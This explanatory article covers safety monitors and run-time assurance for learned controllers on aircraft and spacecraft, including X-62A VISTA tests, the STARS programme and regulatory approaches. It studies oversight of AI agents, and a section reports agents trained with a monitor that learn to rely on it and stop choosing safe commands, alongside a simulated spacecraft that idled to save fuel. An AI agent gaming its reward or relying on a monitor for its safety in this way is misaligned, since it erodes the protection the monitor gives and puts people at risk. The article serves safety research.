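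In an example from *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a neural network uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. Monitors estimate the same distance from GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and can halt the aircraft before it leaves the pavement. But a halted aircraft may block a runway that others need, as an aircraft does after Autoland lands it.

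Cofer's team therefore added a requirement to minimise unnecessary stops and a command to slow down. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. To provoke errors, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report how many stops the slower speed avoided.

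Spacecraft face a cruder version of the same trade-off. In "safe mode", a spacecraft with a fault turns its solar panels towards the Sun and tries to regain contact with the ground. This protects the spacecraft but interrupts its work. AIAA warns that monitors in general should not be too conservative.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The best-known flight tests of learned agents use the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force flies with the defence research agency DARPA. An earlier DARPA agent beat a human pilot in all five simulated dogfights, but The Washington Times (2024) reports that nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

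Developers trained and tested the X-62A's agents for compliance with the flight envelope, collision avoidance and combat training rules, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents taught themselves through "billions" of simulations. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the aircraft's safety trips let the team revise an agent and fly it again within hours.

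The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023, an agent fought mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Defense One (2024) quotes DARPA's programme manager as saying the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. Two pilots aboard the agent's aircraft could disengage it with a switch, which Edwards Air Force Base says they never used during the dogfights.

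Neither pilot used the switch, which is some evidence that the agent respected its limits. But this shows only that neither saw a need to intervene. The agent could still have come close to a limit or broken a training rule. DARPA has kept the results of the dogfights secret.

A later series tested compliance with limits more directly, though with a human flying. In September 2024, pilots on the X-62A tried to push a barrier-based monitor past its limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports success at all 14 test points, which are too few to establish a low failure rate. If the points were a random sample, the monitor could fail at up to 19% of similar points, at 95% confidence. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired such a monitor with a learned controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

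### The latest combat aircraft tests

In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. This count measures how well the agent pursued its individual objective.

Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that, in a parallel programme, Air Force testers ran another company's agent on the aircraft and tested improved safety rules, which stop an autonomous vehicle from breaking limits set by its users. Kohler does not say how many attempted violations or interventions there were, so the article does not show how well the rules worked.

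In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an F-16 converted from the regular fleet, under human supervision. Mock dogfights within visual range have since become routine for AI systems, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes combat beyond visual range as the next step. Four uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft are now undergoing their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*. These aircraft have no safety pilot on board, so they depend more on monitors and remote personnel.

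Flight tests also leave a margin around the most important limits. The plan in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* gives a learned wingman both a monitor and a human safety pilot, with enough space for the pilot to recover the aircraft. The margin is sensible, but because of it, a successful test shows little about what the agent would do beyond it.

### Learned control in orbit and the STARS programme

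Researchers have also tested learned control in space, on a smaller scale. In May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory used it to move Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. That October, a team at the University of Würzburg used a neural network to turn the small satellite InnoCube to a chosen attitude. Both tests mainly checked whether a network trained in simulation could carry out a commanded movement in space, so they provide little evidence about conflicts with a larger system.

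The US Air Force Research Laboratory's STARS programme worked on such conflicts on the ground. Its learned agents fly satellites around another spacecraft to inspect it. A monitor enforces 14 constraints at once, including limits on separation, speed, temperature and battery charge. Most of them fit the barrier condition, and a switching monitor handles those that don't, such as a cap on total fuel use.

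Operators can rank the constraints, change their values or turn them off. This lets them adapt a cautious monitor to the mission, but safety then depends on their choices. Hobbs and colleagues left testing the interface with experienced operators to future work.

The team tested the agents and monitor on drones that moved like satellites in orbit. With real position data and disturbances, the agents stayed on task and within their safety constraints. On processors suitable for some spacecraft, the networks and most versions of the monitor needed well under two milliseconds per decision. In a separate test at Georgia Tech, a person used a joystick to steer a platform that represented a satellite, and the monitor kept the platform's sensor from pointing into a forbidden zone. These tests show that a monitor can run fast enough and handle imperfect data, but the programme did not test the agents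 and monitor together in space.

### Agents that come to rely on a monitor

Engineers can also run a monitor during training so that the agent never crashes, but the agent may then learn to rely on the monitor for safety. If the monitor replaces every dangerous command with a safe one and the agent receives no penalty, the reward gives the agent no incentive to choose safe commands itself.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. They used ten random starting points for each setup and ran every trained agent 100 times, both with and without the monitor. The results below come from one learning algorithm and one type of switching monitor.

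| Task | Penalty when the monitor intervenes | Success with monitor | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, the agents trained without a penalty for relying on the monitor depended on it heavily. Adding a penalty reduced the dependence but did not remove it. The penalty was 0.001 points per time step, compared with 1 point for docking, so an agent could rely on the monitor for 100 steps and lose only a tenth of the docking reward. Hamilton and colleagues did not test larger penalties. Dependence also varied with the random starting point, so one agent that does not depend on the monitor is not enough to show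 that the training method is sound.

Training without a monitor and penalising the agent for breaking limits succeeded most consistently. This is practical in a simulator but not on a real aircraft. When training has to stay safe throughout, Hamilton and colleagues recommend penalising the agent each time the monitor intervenes.

Training with a monitor can improve what an agent learns, especially if the monitor will always be present in operation. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents try to control a system with as few commands as possible. Removing both the monitor and its penalty from training made commands to a simulated quadrotor more frequent, cutting the average time between them from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds, and the aircraft strayed further from its target state.

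An agent's dependence on its monitor still matters for safety, because the monitor can fail. Suppose an agent gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such command in 10,000. A dangerous command then gets through once in 10 million hours. If the agent has learned to rely on the monitor and gives a dangerous command every hour, the same monitor lets one through every 10,000 hours.

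### Guard the learned part or seek assurance in it?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe two approaches to making such systems safe. In the *dependability* approach, engineers rely on guards they understand almost completely and assume little or nothing about the learned part. In the *trustworthiness* approach, they look for evidence that the learned part itself behaves well. Bloomfield and Rushby concentrate on the first but think real systems need some of both.

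The case for guards starts with the limits of testing. The most serious failures on airliners must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and confirming that rate by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Strong evidence that the design has no faults can greatly reduce the testing needed, but that evidence comes from understanding how the system works, which engineers can do for a small guard but not for a large neural network.

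A guard has to detect the danger, which can be difficult. Auto GCAS can do this fairly easily because mountains don't move and engineers can store a map of them. A guard that has to recognise a drone with no transponder may need a camera and its own neural network. Cofer likewise asks whether engineers can always make the monitor and backup simpler to verify than the part they guard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using layers of guards, with simpler ones checking those that use machine learning, and different kinds of sensors so that one error does not make every guard fail.

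In *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues (2025) call for research into assuring the learned components themselves. STARS researchers and partners at Stanford have taken a step toward this by proving that a neural network for two-dimensional docking would always guide a spacecraft to its target from anywhere in a given region, and never hit it too fast. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs work only for small networks with few inputs and simple motion.

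Misalignment is another reason to examine the learned part, because a guard enforces only the limits it is given. Quinn's simulated spacecraft sometimes did nothing, to avoid wasting fuel, and a collision monitor would not have intervened. Guards are the stronger safeguard for limits that engineers can state and measure, but showing that an agent also serves the mission requires evidence about the agent.

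AIAA recommends managing risk instead of trying to prove a whole autonomous system safe. Developers would identify the main threats, spend most of their effort on those, and use operating limits to contain the remaining risk. For example, an agent with limited evidence of safety might fly only over empty land. For complex learned agents, the task force suggests basing the safety case on a simpler monitor. Kerianne Hobbs, who led the task force, also led the STARS paper, so this advice comes partly from people who develop monitors.

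The usual measure of risk is the probability of failure, but the AIAA task force concedes that this may not suit a neural network. A finished network usually gives the same response to the same state, but a slightly different state can produce a drastically different response. The task force thinks aviation probably needs another measure but does not propose one.

### What regulators ask for

Current approval methods suit safety monitors better than learned agents. Developers who follow the software standard DO-178C must show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Cofer points out that nobody can trace the contents of a learned network back to requirements. A monitor partly solves this problem because it can stop the network's unexpected behaviour from affecting the aircraft.

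The standard ASTM F3269 sets out this approach for drones. Cofer describes its goal as persuading the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let developers change a guarded function without recertifying the whole vehicle. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety recommends starting with lower-risk uses. It also distinguishes systems that finish learning before approval from those that keep learning in service.

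The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has put more emphasis on the learned part. In its 2024 guidance, the agency asks for "learning assurance", which includes evidence about the training data and about how well a model handles data it has not seen. In November 2025 it proposed more formal specifications based on this work. The 2024 guidance covered models that learn from collected data, but the agency left reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train the STARS agents, for later.
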